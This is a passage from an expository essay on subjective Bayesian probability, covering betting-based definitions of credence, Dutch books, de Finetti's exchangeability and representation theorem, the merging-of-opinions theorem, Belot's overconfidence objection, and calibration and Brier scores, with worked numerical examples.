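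The drawback of this reply is that nobody can observe a virtual bet. De Finetti wanted to define probability through observable decisions, and a bet that takes place only in someone's head is not one. The imagined odds can only express a degree of belief the person already has. Eriksson and Hájek, in a 2007 paper that Elliot follows on this point, treat degree of belief as a basic concept that doesn't need to be defined through betting or anything else. Elliot also argues against the definition by imagining a person who does not care about money. Every price would suit this person equally well, so the bet would not determine a degree of belief, yet they could still be 70% confident of rain.

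These objections succeed against the claim that a credence *is* a betting price. D'Agostini needs only the weaker claim that people can usually express their beliefs as odds, which so far seems right, though the odds will often be rough. De Finetti admitted that exact credences are a fiction, but thought the fiction harmless as long as people remember that their conclusions are only as precise as the numbers they started with.

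### Honesty and the opponent's choice

A reversible bet relies on people not knowing which side they will be on to keep them honest, but they may be able to guess. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains, and the forecaster is 70% confident of rain but knows that the opponent is only 40% confident. If the forecaster names a price of $41, the opponent will consider the ticket overpriced and sell it. The forecaster then pays $41 for a ticket they consider worth $70. An experimenter who took the price as a measure of belief would conclude that the forecaster was 41% confident, which is close to the opponent's confidence.

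The forecaster can profit even without knowing the opponent's credence. Elliot works out the best price for a forecaster who thinks the opponent's credence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the forecaster's own credence is a, the best price is a/2 + 1/4, which is 60% for a credence of 70%. There is then a 60% chance that the opponent's credence is below the price, so the forecaster buys for $60 a ticket worth $70 to them, and a 40% chance that it is above the price, so the forecaster has to sell the ticket for $60. The expected gain is 0.6 × $10 − 0.4 × $10 = $2, compared with zero for an honest price of $70. By the same formula, a person who is 99% sure would name 74.5%, and a person who is 10% sure would name 30%. The best price equals the forecaster's credence only when that credence is 50%.

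These figures depend on what the forecaster assumes about the opponent. A forecaster who thinks the opponent's credence is as likely to be above their own as below it does best by stating a price that matches their own credence. Forecasters who believe that the opponent shares their information and opinion also gain nothing by stating a different price. But, as Elliot says, a definition of belief should not work only in special cases.

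De Finetti responded to this problem in the 1970s by arguing that forecasters who try to outguess the opponent may guess wrong and end up with a bad bet, so they should name the price that is fair on both sides. Elliot objects that this reasoning would rule out far too much, because any action someone expects to be beneficial might rest on a mistake. In one of his last papers, which Gillies quotes, de Finetti conceded that betting belongs to game theory, not probability. By then he had replaced bets with proper scoring rules, which compare a forecast with the outcome, so there is no opponent to outguess.

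Even a forecaster who isn't trying to outguess anyone may not reveal their credence. Elliot discusses an example of this from the philosopher Brian Hedden. Someone with credences of 40% in rain and 50% in no rain will consider 40/90 of the payout, or about 44%, a fair price for buying or selling a ticket on rain. For a ticket on no rain, the fair price is 50/90, or about 56%. These prices add up to 100%, so the person's betting odds are coherent even though their credences are not. They might welcome the correction, but it hides the incoherence that the Dutch book was supposed to reveal.

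Elliot concludes that the reversible bet is at most a private aid to thinking, because people who want to maximize their winnings may shade the price, and people who are honest anyway could just say what they believe. D'Agostini's virtual bets can still help people find out what they themselves think. There is nobody to outguess in a virtual bet, so it can show a person that they don't believe a number they have been quoting. A gardener who says 70% but privately believes 30% would discover the mismatch, at least if they were willing to consider the bet. If the gardener really believes the 70%, a bet at those odds will seem fair on both sides.

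### Knowledge and other people's odds

D'Agostini gives a good example of what a virtual bet can reveal. Physicists have long searched for magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with only one magnetic pole. If a researcher runs a cheap one-square-metre detector for a day and finds none, a standard calculation, which starts by treating every possible arrival rate as equally probable, gives a 95% probability that fewer than three monopoles per square metre arrive each day. The researcher might publish this without hesitation. But it also means there is a 5% probability that more than 1,095 per square metre arrive each year. The researcher would immediately refuse to bet on that at 1 to 19, because detectors of about a thousand square metres have run for many years without finding a convincing signal.

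The question about the bet made the researcher consult what they already knew. The published number was coherent, so an opponent could not have made a Dutch book against it, but it did not account for the other detectors. Someone who had never heard of them would have had no objection to the 1-to-19 bet.

The cheese believer is a more extreme example. They will buy or sell a $100 ticket on cheese at $99 and a $100 ticket on no cheese at $1. If an opponent sells them both tickets, the believer pays $100 and gets $100 back. If the opponent buys both, the believer receives $100 and pays out $100. By the converse theorem, no other combination of stakes guarantees the opponent a profit either. Anyone who knows about Moon rock can buy the no-cheese ticket for $1 and confidently expect to collect $100, but that isn't a Dutch book, because they would lose the dollar if the Moon were cheese.

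The accuracy argument doesn't rule out confidence that the Moon is made of cheese either. Any lower credence would be less accurate if the Moon were made of cheese, so none is more accurate in every case.

Knowing that other people offer different odds could perhaps push people toward agreement. There is a Dutch book argument for agreement, which Pettigrew traces to work by Ryder in 1981 and Gillies in 1991. If two people have different credences in the same proposition, an opponent can make bets with them that guarantee the pair a combined loss. For example, a geologist who is 1% sure that the Moon is cheese will sell a ticket that pays $100 if it is cheese for $1, and someone who is 99% sure will buy the same ticket for $99. An opponent who trades with both of them makes $98 whether or not the Moon is cheese.

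But neither person is certain to lose individually. If the Moon is rock, the believer loses $99 and the geologist gains $1. If it is cheese, the believer gains $1 and the geologist loses $99. Each considers their own bet fair, so their certain combined loss is a reason to agree only if they share their money, like a couple or a business. Pettigrew also rejects the betting version of the argument. Nor does that version show who should change their view, since the opponent's profit would also vanish if the geologist moved to 99%. The accuracy version has the same weakness. If both moved to 50%, their combined squared error on the question of cheese would fall from about 0.98 to 0.5 whatever the Moon is made of, yet a geologist who became 50% confident in a cheese Moon would be making a serious mistake.

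Other people's odds also matter as evidence. A person who learns that every geologist would sell cheese tickets for $1 should wonder what geologists know. D'Agostini is right that a responsible person asks this. But the duty to ask comes from the general requirement to use all of one's evidence, which neither the axioms nor the reversible bet implies. A believer who thinks that all geologists are part of a hoax can take their odds into account, remain 99% sure and still be coherent.

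Gillies recounts that de Finetti had his students state betting odds on Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter was nearly always the most successful because he knew the most about football. The students' odds could all have been coherent and still been less successful than his.

So D'Agostini's conclusion that subjective probabilities are not arbitrary holds for people who bet in good faith and use everything they know. But it holds mostly because of their good faith and knowledge, and little because of coherence in the narrow sense of obeying the axioms.

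### Which kinds of arbitrariness coherence removes

Coherence by itself allows any prior from 0 to 1 for a single proposition that logic leaves open. The probability axioms limit the choice only once the person has settled some of their other credences. For example, someone who gives 70% to rain can give no more than 70% to rain with thunder.

Coherence does not exclude groundless priors. The person with the hat and the meteorologist offer identical odds on rain, so any set of bets that is safe for one is safe for the other.

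Coherence offers limited protection against *unresponsive* priors. Lewis's argument rules out planning to respond to evidence in ways that conflict with one's own conditional credences, but it allows conditional credences that make the evidence irrelevant from the start, like those of the believer who expects a hoax. The onlooker who gave the all-white box a credence of zero would have to sell a $100 ticket on that box for nothing, a bet they might lose and could never win. Since the loss isn't certain, this is not a Dutch book in the usual sense, though Elliot notes that one can also use betting arguments to defend regularity, which would exclude the zero. Regularity would still allow a credence of one in a billion, which would take a great deal of evidence to raise to a noticeable level.

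Coherence is most effective at ruling out *description-dependent* priors, though only within one person's beliefs. Two descriptions of the same event must get the same credence, because otherwise an opponent can buy a ticket at the lower price and sell it back under the other description at the higher price. In the example of the car, an onlooker who gave 50% to a time under a minute and a half and 67% to a speed above 40 miles an hour would lose $17 for certain on a pair of $100 tickets. If one onlooker reasons from times and holds the first credence, while another reasons from speeds and holds the second, neither faces a certain loss. An onlooker who notices the conflict in their own credences has to settle on one number for both descriptions, but coherence permits 50%, 67% and everything in between.

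## Frequencies and shared evidence: when different priors converge

The probability axioms don't require the two onlookers to agree about the car, but watching it make the trip a few hundred times would probably bring them closer to agreeing. Subjective Bayesians often answer the charge of arbitrariness by saying that people may start from different priors but will usually end up agreeing if they keep learning from the same observations. De Finetti explained why this happens in a long series of yes-or-no observations, and the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result in 1962. Both results depend on conditions that coherence does not impose.

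### Exchangeability

Suppose a forensic laboratory tests ten items from a consignment for counterfeits. Each test is positive or negative, so there are 1,024 possible sequences of results, and a coherent scientist must give them probabilities that add up to 100%. Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciliation of subjective probabilities and frequencies in forensic science*, point out that a scientist who thinks the order of the results doesn't matter needs only 11 probabilities, one for each possible count of positives from none to ten. If the scientist gives 12% to exactly three positives, for example, each of the 120 sequences with three positives gets 0.1%.

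A series is *exchangeable* for a person if rearranging the results never changes the probability the person gives them. The draws in the six-box game are exchangeable for the onlooker, because somebody puts the ball back after each draw. The onlooker gives a probability of 1/15 to each of the sequences white, white, black; white, black, white; and black, white, white.

De Finetti introduced this idea to replace the common description of a possibly bent coin as having a constant but unknown probability of heads. For him, a probability is a degree of belief, and people's own beliefs cannot be unknown to them. In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (1951), he argued that people who suspect a coin is bent don't think the tosses are independent either. If they did, the result of one toss would not change their credence in heads on the next, but they become more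 confident of heads after seeing a run of them. Instead, they think the order of the results makes no difference.

### The representation theorem

The six-box game shows one way to produce an exchangeable series, which is to fix a proportion that the onlooker doesn't know and then draw repeatedly. De Finetti's representation theorem runs in the other direction. Anyone who judges an endless series exchangeable has the same credences as somebody drawing, with replacement, from a box whose proportion of white balls they don't know. If θ stands for the proportion, and f(θ) describes how the person spreads their credence over its possible values, then the probability of any particular sequence with k successes in n trials is

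P(sequence) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ f(θ) dθ, taken over all θ from 0 to 1.

With only six possible boxes, the integral becomes a sum of six terms, each multiplied by 1/6. In *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, Poirier (2010) describes such beliefs as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments and notes that similar theorems lead to other familiar statistical models.

The person doesn't have to believe that a box or an objective chance exists. They can read θ as the share of successes in the endless series. They only have to judge that order doesn't matter, and the theorem then gives them a prior over θ that they can update by Bayes' rule. After many trials, θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is much larger when θ is close to the observed frequency k/n than anywhere else. Unless f(θ) excludes that region, the posterior therefore concentrates around k/n, and the person's credence in a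 success on the next trial moves close to k/n too. De Finetti thought this explained, as far as anyone can sensibly ask, why people expect future frequencies to resemble past ones.

The theorem also settles part of the puzzle about ravens. Suppose a person judges an endless series of ravens exchangeable and sees a black one. Bayes' rule multiplies the credence in each value of θ by θ itself and then rescales, so high values gain at the expense of low ones. If the person's credence that the next raven would be black was m, it becomes

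m + (variance of θ) / m,

where the variance measures how widely the person's credence is spread over the values of θ. A variance is never negative, so the credence cannot fall, either after this raven or after any later black one. In the six-box game, m is 1/2 and the variance is 7/60, which gives the familiar 73% after one white ball, and another white ball takes it to 82%. The credence stays the same only if the variance is zero, which means that the person is already certain of the proportion. Someone who treats every sequence of ravens as equally probable is in this position, because they are certain that θ is 1/2.

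This argument works only if the series is endless. The birdwatcher who was certain that exactly half of the valley's 200 ravens were black could judge the order irrelevant and still, after seeing a black raven, lower their credence that the next would be black, though the first would lower it only from 50% to 99/199, or 49.7%. Neth's prior that favoured mixed pairs of emeralds is also exchangeable, but it cannot belong to an endless exchangeable series. Someone taking two emeralds from a bag of two green and two blue would have the same credences, and no exchangeable series of more than four emeralds is compatible with them.

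Coherence does not require anyone to judge a series exchangeable. Suppose a gambler thinks heads is "due" after tails, and so gives heads 75% after tails and 25% after heads. If they give heads 50% on the first toss, they give about 28% to heads, tails, heads but only about 9% to heads, heads, tails. Both sequences contain two heads, so the gambler's probabilities depend on order. They can announce these odds in advance, update on every toss by Bayes' rule, and never face a Dutch book. This is why de Canson argues that radical subjectivism amounts to scepticism about induction. De Canson also argues that explaining present opinions by an earlier prior doesn't help, because expectations about the unobserved are equally hard to justify at any time.

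### Three priors and a thousand seeds

Suppose four people want to know what proportion of a new kind of seed will sprout, and each thinks the order of the seeds is irrelevant. Three of them have priors from the Beta family, which statisticians often use because the arithmetic is easy. Two numbers, a and b, specify each Beta prior, and it works as if the person had already seen a seeds sprout and b fail. The formula in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the person's credence that the next seed will sprout, after k successes in n trials:

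(a + k) / (a + b + n).

A beginner has the prior (1, 1), which treats all proportions as equally probable. A merchant who has done well with similar seeds has (30, 10), and a neighbour who has had bad luck with them has (2, 18). The fourth person, who bred the seeds, is certain that exactly 75% of them will sprout in the long run. All four now watch the same trial:

| Person | Before the trial | After 3 of 10 sprout | After 300 of 1,000 sprout |
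|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.300 |
| Merchant (30, 10) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.317 |
| Neighbour (2, 18) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.296 |
| Breeder, certain of 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Each of the three Beta predictions is a weighted average of the person's starting credence, with weight a + b, and the observed frequency, with weight n. After ten seeds, the merchant's 40 imaginary seeds still outweigh the ten real ones. After a thousand, they have little effect. The merchant and the neighbour began 65 percentage points apart and finish about two points apart, without either having to persuade the other.

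The breeder and the merchant gave the same answer before the trial, but they spread their credence differently over the possible proportions. The breeder gives zero credence to every proportion except 75%, and so has to regard the 700 failures as bad luck. This prior is unresponsive to evidence in the same way as the prior of the onlooker who ruled out the all-white box.

### Green and grue

Everyone in the seed trial counted the same thing. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the choice of what to count matters as much as the counting. He defined a thing as "grue", roughly, if people examine it before a certain date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. If people examine a hundred emeralds before that date and all are green, then all of them are also grue.

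One person judges the emeralds exchangeable with respect to being green, and another with respect to being grue. Both start from the beginner's prior and have seen the same hundred emeralds, all of which counted as successes for each of them. By the formula for Beta priors, the first person gives a probability of 101/102, or about 99%, to the next emerald being green. The second gives the same probability to its being grue, which now means blue because the date has passed.

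Coherence allows a person to treat both descriptions as exchangeable instead of choosing between them, but they then learn nothing from green emeralds about the colour of others. Suppose the person has seen one green emerald. Exchangeability for green requires them to give the same credence to the next emerald being green as to a later one, examined only after the date, being green. Exchangeability for grue requires them to give the same credence to the next emerald being green as to the later one being blue. The later emerald is therefore equally likely to be green or blue. If those are the only possible colours, each gets 50%, and so does green for the next emerald. The same reasoning applies however many green emeralds the person has seen.

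Knowledge of emeralds gives a reason to reject "grue". An emerald's colour depends on its chemistry, and the date on which somebody looks at it doesn't alter its chemistry. This is a better objection than that the definition of "grue" mentions a date, because a person who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (green and blue exchanged) would have to mention a date to define "green". Where a date does make a difference, people should take it into account. If a laboratory replaces a faulty instrument after its hundredth measurement, nobody should treat the later readings as exchangeable with the earlier ones.

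Taroni and colleagues describe more ordinary cases. Measurements of one substance may be exchangeable within each laboratory but not across laboratories that use different procedures. A doctor may treat all patients' records as exchangeable, then learn the patients' sex and decide that men and women belong in separate series. A judgement of exchangeability depends on what the person knows, and it can stop being reasonable when they learn more. De Finetti's theorem describes what follows from judging observations exchangeable, but people have to decide for themselves which observations to treat that way.

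### Known chances and reference classes

Many Bayesians add a rule that links credences directly to objective chances, which Lewis called the Principal Principle. In its simplest form, the rule is that someone who knows that an event has a chance of c, and has no further information about the outcome, should have a credence of c in the event. If someone knows that a coin is fair, their credence in heads should be 50%. The condition about further information is necessary because someone who has already seen the coin land heads should be certain of heads, even though its chance was 50% beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls information that leaves the rule in force "admissible", and reports that philosophers still disagree about how to define it.

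This *chance-matching* rules out some coherent credences, such as 90% in heads for a coin known to be fair. It is also important in statistics because it makes people agree about likelihoods. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6. Everyone who follows the principle will agree that heads is 1.5 times as probable if the chance is 0.6 as if it is 0.4. But the principle does not determine their priors for the two hypotheses. If one toss lands heads, someone who gave the 0.6 hypothesis a probability of 50% will raise it to 60%, and someone who gave it 10% will raise it to about 14%.

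De Finetti, who did not believe in objective chances, thought statisticians could do without the principle. A person who judges the tosses exchangeable will move towards the observed frequency without mentioning a chance. For long series of similar events, the practical results are almost the same as with the principle. But exchangeability doesn't determine what to think of a coin before anyone has tossed it, and the principle applies only where somebody already knows the chance, so neither determines what credence the farmer should have in rain tomorrow.

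Frequencies are much easier to find than chances, but they raise the problem of choosing a *reference class*, the group of cases in which to count, as in the earlier examples of Thomas's exam and the meteorologist's "similar days". Stewart and Sterkenburg's *Peirce, Pedigree, Probability* discusses an example that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took up in 1867. There were figures for how many Englishmen and how many people with consumption (tuberculosis) survived their first year in Madeira, but none for Englishmen with consumption. Peirce held that in such a case the right credence is unknown, and that people should admit that they don't know what to believe.

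Suppose an insurer has to quote a price for an Englishman with consumption. In this invented example, 95% of English visitors and 60% of consumptive visitors survive the year. The survival rate for English visitors with consumption could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%, since there may be too few of them to affect either figure. A narrower class resembles the man more closely but has fewer records, and the narrowest class contains only him.

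Bayesians can use both kinds of reference class together. Suppose the insurer treats the 60% for all consumptive visitors as worth 20 patients, which makes the prior (12, 8), and then learns that three English patients went to Madeira and all survived. The new credence is 15/23, or about 65%, well below the 100% survival rate among those three. But the insurer had to choose a weight of 20 patients rather than 5 or 200, and could not derive that choice from the survival counts. In de Finetti's terms, choosing a reference class means deciding which cases to treat as exchangeable with the one in question. Courts face the same decision when they use population frequencies as evidence.

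### The merging theorem

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is more general, because it doesn't require anyone to judge a series exchangeable. It covers any two people who update on the same endless stream of observations. Call their priors P and Q, and let dₙ be the largest difference between their probabilities for any event in the stream after both have seen the first n observations. If Q gives zero probability to every event to which P gives zero (Q is then *absolutely continuous* with respect to P), the person with prior Q is certain that dₙ will shrink to zero. If the condition holds in both directions, both people are certain of it.

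The proof uses the ratio of the probabilities that the priors Q and P gave to the observations so far. With Q-probability 1, this ratio converges to a positive number. Each new observation multiplies the ratio by the probability Q gave that observation divided by the probability P gave it. So once the ratio has almost stopped changing, the two people must be giving nearly the same probabilities to what they see.

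The six-box game shows why the condition is asymmetric. The open-minded onlooker considered all six boxes equally probable, while the dogmatic one ruled out the all-white box. Once somebody draws a black ball, the open-minded onlooker also rules out the all-white box, and the two agree exactly from then on. The dogmatic onlooker is certain that this will happen, because every box they consider possible contains a black ball. The open-minded onlooker gives it a probability of only 5/6. If the box is all white, the two will never converge, because the open-minded onlooker's probability of white on the next draw will approach 100% and the dogmatic onlooker's will approach 80%.

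People can agree about the next observation long before they agree about everything. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic with the prior (1, 8), who starts with a credence of 11% in heads, and an optimist with (8, 1), who starts with 89%. After 600 tosses of a coin with a 65% chance of heads, their credences in heads on the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. But dₙ is still 0.23, down from 0.99, so they still differ by 23 points on some questions about the long run, such as whether the eventual share of heads will be above a particular value close to 64%.

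Subjective Bayesians have emphasized such results. Stewart and Sterkenburg report that the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman and the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1963 that this merging of opinions is one reason people call empirical research objective. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the theorem as a promise of agreement among people who are rational "(and not too opinionated)". The phrase in brackets refers to absolute continuity, a demanding requirement.

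### Time, zeros and likelihoods

The theorem puts no limit on how much evidence convergence can take. Suppose the seed merchant had started with (3,000, 1,000) instead of (30, 10). Their credence before the trial would still be 0.75, but after 300 successes in 1,000 it would be 0.66, and if the frequency stayed at 30%, they would need 176,000 seeds to come within a percentage point of it. No number of seeds would be enough for everybody, since somebody else could have started with (3 million, 1 million). Unless it rules out a hypothesis completely, a finite body of evidence has a finite likelihood ratio, so a person with a sufficiently extreme prior can update on it without changing their mind much. For many important questions, such as whether a particular patient will recover, there is also little time for evidence to accumulate.

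Zero priors cause a more permanent disagreement. The breeder is certain that the long-run frequency will be exactly 75%, while the beginner, whose credence is spread smoothly over every proportion, gives zero to any exact figure. Neither prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, and dₙ stays at 1 forever. Banning zeros would solve the problem when there are only a few possibilities, such as the six boxes. It cannot work for a continuous range, because at most nine proportions can each have a credence above 10%, at most 99 above 1%, and so on, which leaves nearly all of them with zero.

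Stewart and Sterkenburg conclude that opinions are guaranteed to merge only if people agree from the outset on which possibilities to dismiss, and that the choice of what to dismiss is arbitrary unless somebody gives a reason for it. They also cite a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart showing that if this condition is relaxed even slightly, opinions can move further apart as people share an endless stream of evidence.

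People must also agree on what the evidence means. Taroni and colleagues state that convergence on frequencies requires shared likelihoods as well as shared data. Suppose two readers are both 50% confident that a minister took a bribe, and a newspaper publishes ten reports of the bribe, each from a separate source. The trusting reader thinks each report is twice as probable if the minister is guilty as if innocent. The suspicious reader thinks the paper protects the guilty and smears the innocent, so each report is half as probable if the minister is guilty. After ten reports, the trusting reader's odds on guilt are 1,024 to 1, and the suspicious reader's are 1 to 1,024.

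This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only events in the stream of observations. The two readers gave identical probabilities to every possible sequence of reports from the start, and they still agree about what the newspaper will print next. They disagree about the minister, whom they have never observed. The philosopher Gordon Belot gives a simpler example of evidence that cannot settle a question. Tossing a coin for ever can reveal how biased it is, but not whether it is a nickel or a dime.

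### Belot's charge of overconfidence

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) objects mainly to what coherent people must believe about their own future success. He compares an easy problem with a hard one. The easy problem is to find the bias of a coin from endless tosses. A person who gives some credence to every range of biases, however narrow, is practically guaranteed to converge on the true bias, whatever it is.

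The hard problem is to decide whether an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, revealed one digit at a time, is periodic, meaning that one block repeats for ever. No finite stretch of digits can settle this, because any finite stretch could begin either a periodic sequence or a non-periodic one. Belot sets a modest standard of success, which is that a person's credence that the sequence is periodic should eventually stay at or above 50% if it is periodic and below 50% if it isn't.

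Suppose a person gives 50% to the digits being tosses of a fair coin and divides the rest among all the periodic sequences, with 1% for "01" repeated. If the first 20 digits are 0101 and so on, the odds in favour of a periodic sequence rise to at least 20,000 to 1, because a fair coin would produce those digits only about once in a million tries. If the pattern then breaks and enough irregular digits follow, the person's credence in a periodic sequence drops below 50%. The digits could then repeat everything so far, again and again, until the credence climbs back above 50%, and then become irregular again. A sequence that keeps alternating in this way will make the person change their mind for ever.

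Belot proves that such failures are unavoidable. Every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, and whatever finite string of digits we choose, some of those sequences begin with it. If a prior is *open-minded*, meaning that no finite set of digits can commit it permanently to one answer, its failures are "typical" in a topological sense. Yet every prior gives its own set of failures a probability of zero. The person in the example must therefore be certain that nobody will ever show them a sequence on which they fail, and must be just as certain of success on the hard problem as on the easy one. Belot considers this a bizarre requirement for a theory of rationality.

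A Bayesian might reply that the sequences on which a prior fails are far-fetched sceptical scenarios, which people may ignore. Belot answers that these are ordinary hypotheses by any normal standard, since observation eventually rules out every false one. A Bayesian could also forbid open-minded priors for such problems. Belot thinks this is unreasonable for someone studying, for example, a physical system that could be either chaotic or periodic in a very complicated way. He adds that a related failure, in the calibration of forecasts, affects all priors, open-minded or not.

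Belot's argument assumes *countable additivity*, which Elga (2015) challenges in *Bayesian humility*. The ordinary addition rule for probabilities covers a finite number of possibilities. Countable additivity extends it to an endless list, so that if every item on the list has probability zero, the whole list must too. Bayesians who don't accept the extension can doubt that they will converge, so Belot's argument does not work against them. De Finetti was one of them. As Gillies explains in *The subjective theory*, he wanted people to be able to treat all the positive whole numbers as equally probable, which countable additivity forbids.

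This reply has a drawback, because the Blackwell–Dubins theorem also relies on countable additivity. A subjective Bayesian who gives it up can be modest about converging, but can no longer use the theorem to promise that opinions will merge. Elga argues in the published version, *Bayesian humility* (2016), that this does not make Bayesianism more vulnerable to the charge of excessive subjectivity. Gillies thinks de Finetti was wrong to reject countable additivity. He cites an argument by Williamson about betting on which positive whole number is printed on a sheet in a sealed parcel. If people may bet on infinitely many numbers, and only a finite amount of money can change hands, the usual Dutch book argument establishes countable additivity too.

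In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues argue that the topological conditions behind Belot's criticism are self-defeating, because they require extreme prior credences about, for example, how observed frequencies behave in the long run. In a topologically typical sequence of 0s and 1s, the share of 1s keeps swinging between almost none and almost all. Someone who expected typical sequences would have to be nearly certain of this behaviour, which is not modest. Cisewski and colleagues prefer to define modesty as a willingness to let new facts resolve disputes between rival opinions.

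Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, answer that Belot never endorsed conditions this strong, and that his argument has a more compelling version. Belot's complaint is that Bayesianism *forbids* people to doubt their eventual success, and one can object to that without saying that anybody is obliged to doubt it. This version of the objection survives the point about strange sequences, though Elga's reply is still available. Either way, people's certainty that they will converge on the truth is a product of their prior, so it cannot be independent evidence that the prior is sound.

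### Does it matter where a prior came from?

Peirce gave an early version of the convergence defence in 1878, when he wrote that investigators may begin with the most antagonistic views but inquiry will lead them to the same conclusion. Stewart and Sterkenburg note the irony that subjective Bayesians now borrow this idea from Peirce, who rejected subjective probability. They use another part of his philosophy to challenge subjective Bayesians.

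Peirce thought that inquiry begins with real doubt and ends when the doubt does. In his view, people have to justify changing their opinions, but not holding opinions they don't doubt. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who developed this view, called the opposite view "pedigree epistemology": that people must justify their present beliefs by tracing where they came from. Many subjective Bayesians sound as if they agree with Peirce and Levi. Savage, for instance, was content to start from whatever opinions people have and let a revealing experiment reduce their differences.

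According to Stewart and Sterkenburg, the merging theorem doesn't fit this attitude. It guarantees agreement only among people whose priors belong to a family of priors that all rule out the same possibilities. If subjective Bayesians require everyone's prior to belong to that family, they are saying that a person's present credences are unjustified unless they came from an approved prior, so they are demanding a pedigree. If they don't require this, they can say only that some people will come to agree and others won't, which is unlikely to impress anyone who thought science needed something firmer.

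Peirce did not always keep to his own principle. He complained that nobody could have a sensible prior for the claim that matter consists of atoms, because there are no statistics about it. Such a prior would make sense, he said, only "if universes were as plenty as blackberries" and people could draw a sample of them from a bag. Stewart and Sterkenburg point out that this too demands a pedigree, because it requires people to have derived their credences from the right kind of evidence. They take no position on whether pedigrees matter and only want to show what follows if they don't.

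Anyone who calls the 70% prior for rain groundless because it was drawn from a hat is criticizing its origin. Those who think this criticism is fair already believe that a prior's origin matters, at least sometimes. They can consistently require priors to meet conditions beyond coherence, but they have to defend those conditions separately. Those who reject every requirement about a prior's origin can criticize the hat only on other grounds, perhaps by pointing to how its forecasts turn out. They must also accept that honest people who reason correctly and share all their information may still disagree. Savage accepted this and wrote that it did not distress him.

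## Calibration: comparing stated probabilities with outcomes

To judge forecasts drawn from a hat by their content rather than their origin, we need a way to compare them with the weather. A single day is not enough, because 70% may have been the right probability of rain even if the day stays dry. But if a forecaster says 70% on a hundred evenings and rain follows only 30 of them, something is wrong with the forecasts. Forecasters are *calibrated* if the things they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they state.

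### Three forecasters

Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and three people forecast the chance of rain each evening. An almanac reader has looked up how often it rains at that time of year and always says 30%. A careful forecaster studies the sky and chooses among three different probabilities. A bold forecaster sees much the same signs but dislikes hedging, and says only 100% or 0%.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Frequency of rain |
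|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almanac reader | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Careful forecaster | 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| | 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| | 0% | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Bold forecaster | 100% | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| | 0% | 70 | 6 | about 9% |

The almanac reader and the careful forecaster are both perfectly calibrated. The bold forecaster is overconfident, because both of the probabilities she states are more extreme than the observed frequencies.

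The almanac reader states only the *base rate*, the overall frequency of rain. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that always stating the base rate is enough for calibration, but that more informative forecasts help people make better decisions and are harder to calibrate. The careful forecaster has better *resolution*, which measures how far the frequency of rain in each group of days differs from the base rate.

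The careful forecaster and the almanac reader are both calibrated, even on a day when the forecaster says 80% and the almanac reader says 30%. Each number matches the frequency of rain in the group of days in which that person puts the day, and the two people group days differently, which is the reference class problem again. Calibration therefore doesn't single out one correct credence for a given day.

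### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score in 1950 that takes both calibration and resolution into account. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The almanac reader's penalty is 0.7² on each of the 30 rainy days and 0.3² on each of the 70 dry ones, for a total of 14.7 + 6.3 = 21, or 0.21 per day. The careful forecaster's penalties add up to 4.8 on the 80% days, 5.4 on the 10% days and nothing on the 0% days, or 0.102 per day. The bold forecaster gets the maximum penalty of 1 on six dry days and six rainy ones, and nothing on the other 88, or 0.12 per day. An overconfident forecaster who knows something about the weather can therefore do much better than a calibrated one who doesn't.

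The score splits into parts. Take all the days on which a forecaster stated the same probability p, and let f be the share of them with rain. The average penalty on those days is

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first term is zero if the forecast matches the frequency. The second depends on how mixed the group is, and is zero if every day in it was wet or every day was dry. Averaging over all the groups, weighted by their number of days, and writing b for the base rate gives

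Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first part measures miscalibration and the second is resolution. The third, called uncertainty, depends only on the weather.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almanac reader | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Careful forecaster | 0 | 0.108 | 0.21 | 0.102 |
| Bold forecaster | 0.017 | 0.107 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

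Because of the third part, Brier scores from different places are hard to compare. A forecaster who always states the base rate scores 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten, though the second forecast takes no more skill. In *Who has the best probabilities*, MacKay (2025) considers several corrections and concludes that none makes the comparison fair.

The bold forecaster sorts days almost as well as the careful one. A listener who knows the record can treat "100%" as 80% and "0%" as about 9%, and the forecasts corrected this way would score 0.103. Calibration is valuable in itself because a listener who doesn't know the record can't make this correction. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes a traveller who lands in a new city, hears the forecast and has to decide whether to unpack an umbrella. If forecasters everywhere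 are calibrated, the traveller can use the same rule in every city, such as carrying an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 70%.

### Why honest forecasts score best

A forecaster with a credence of c in rain who announces p expects a penalty of

c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = (p − c)² + c(1 − c).

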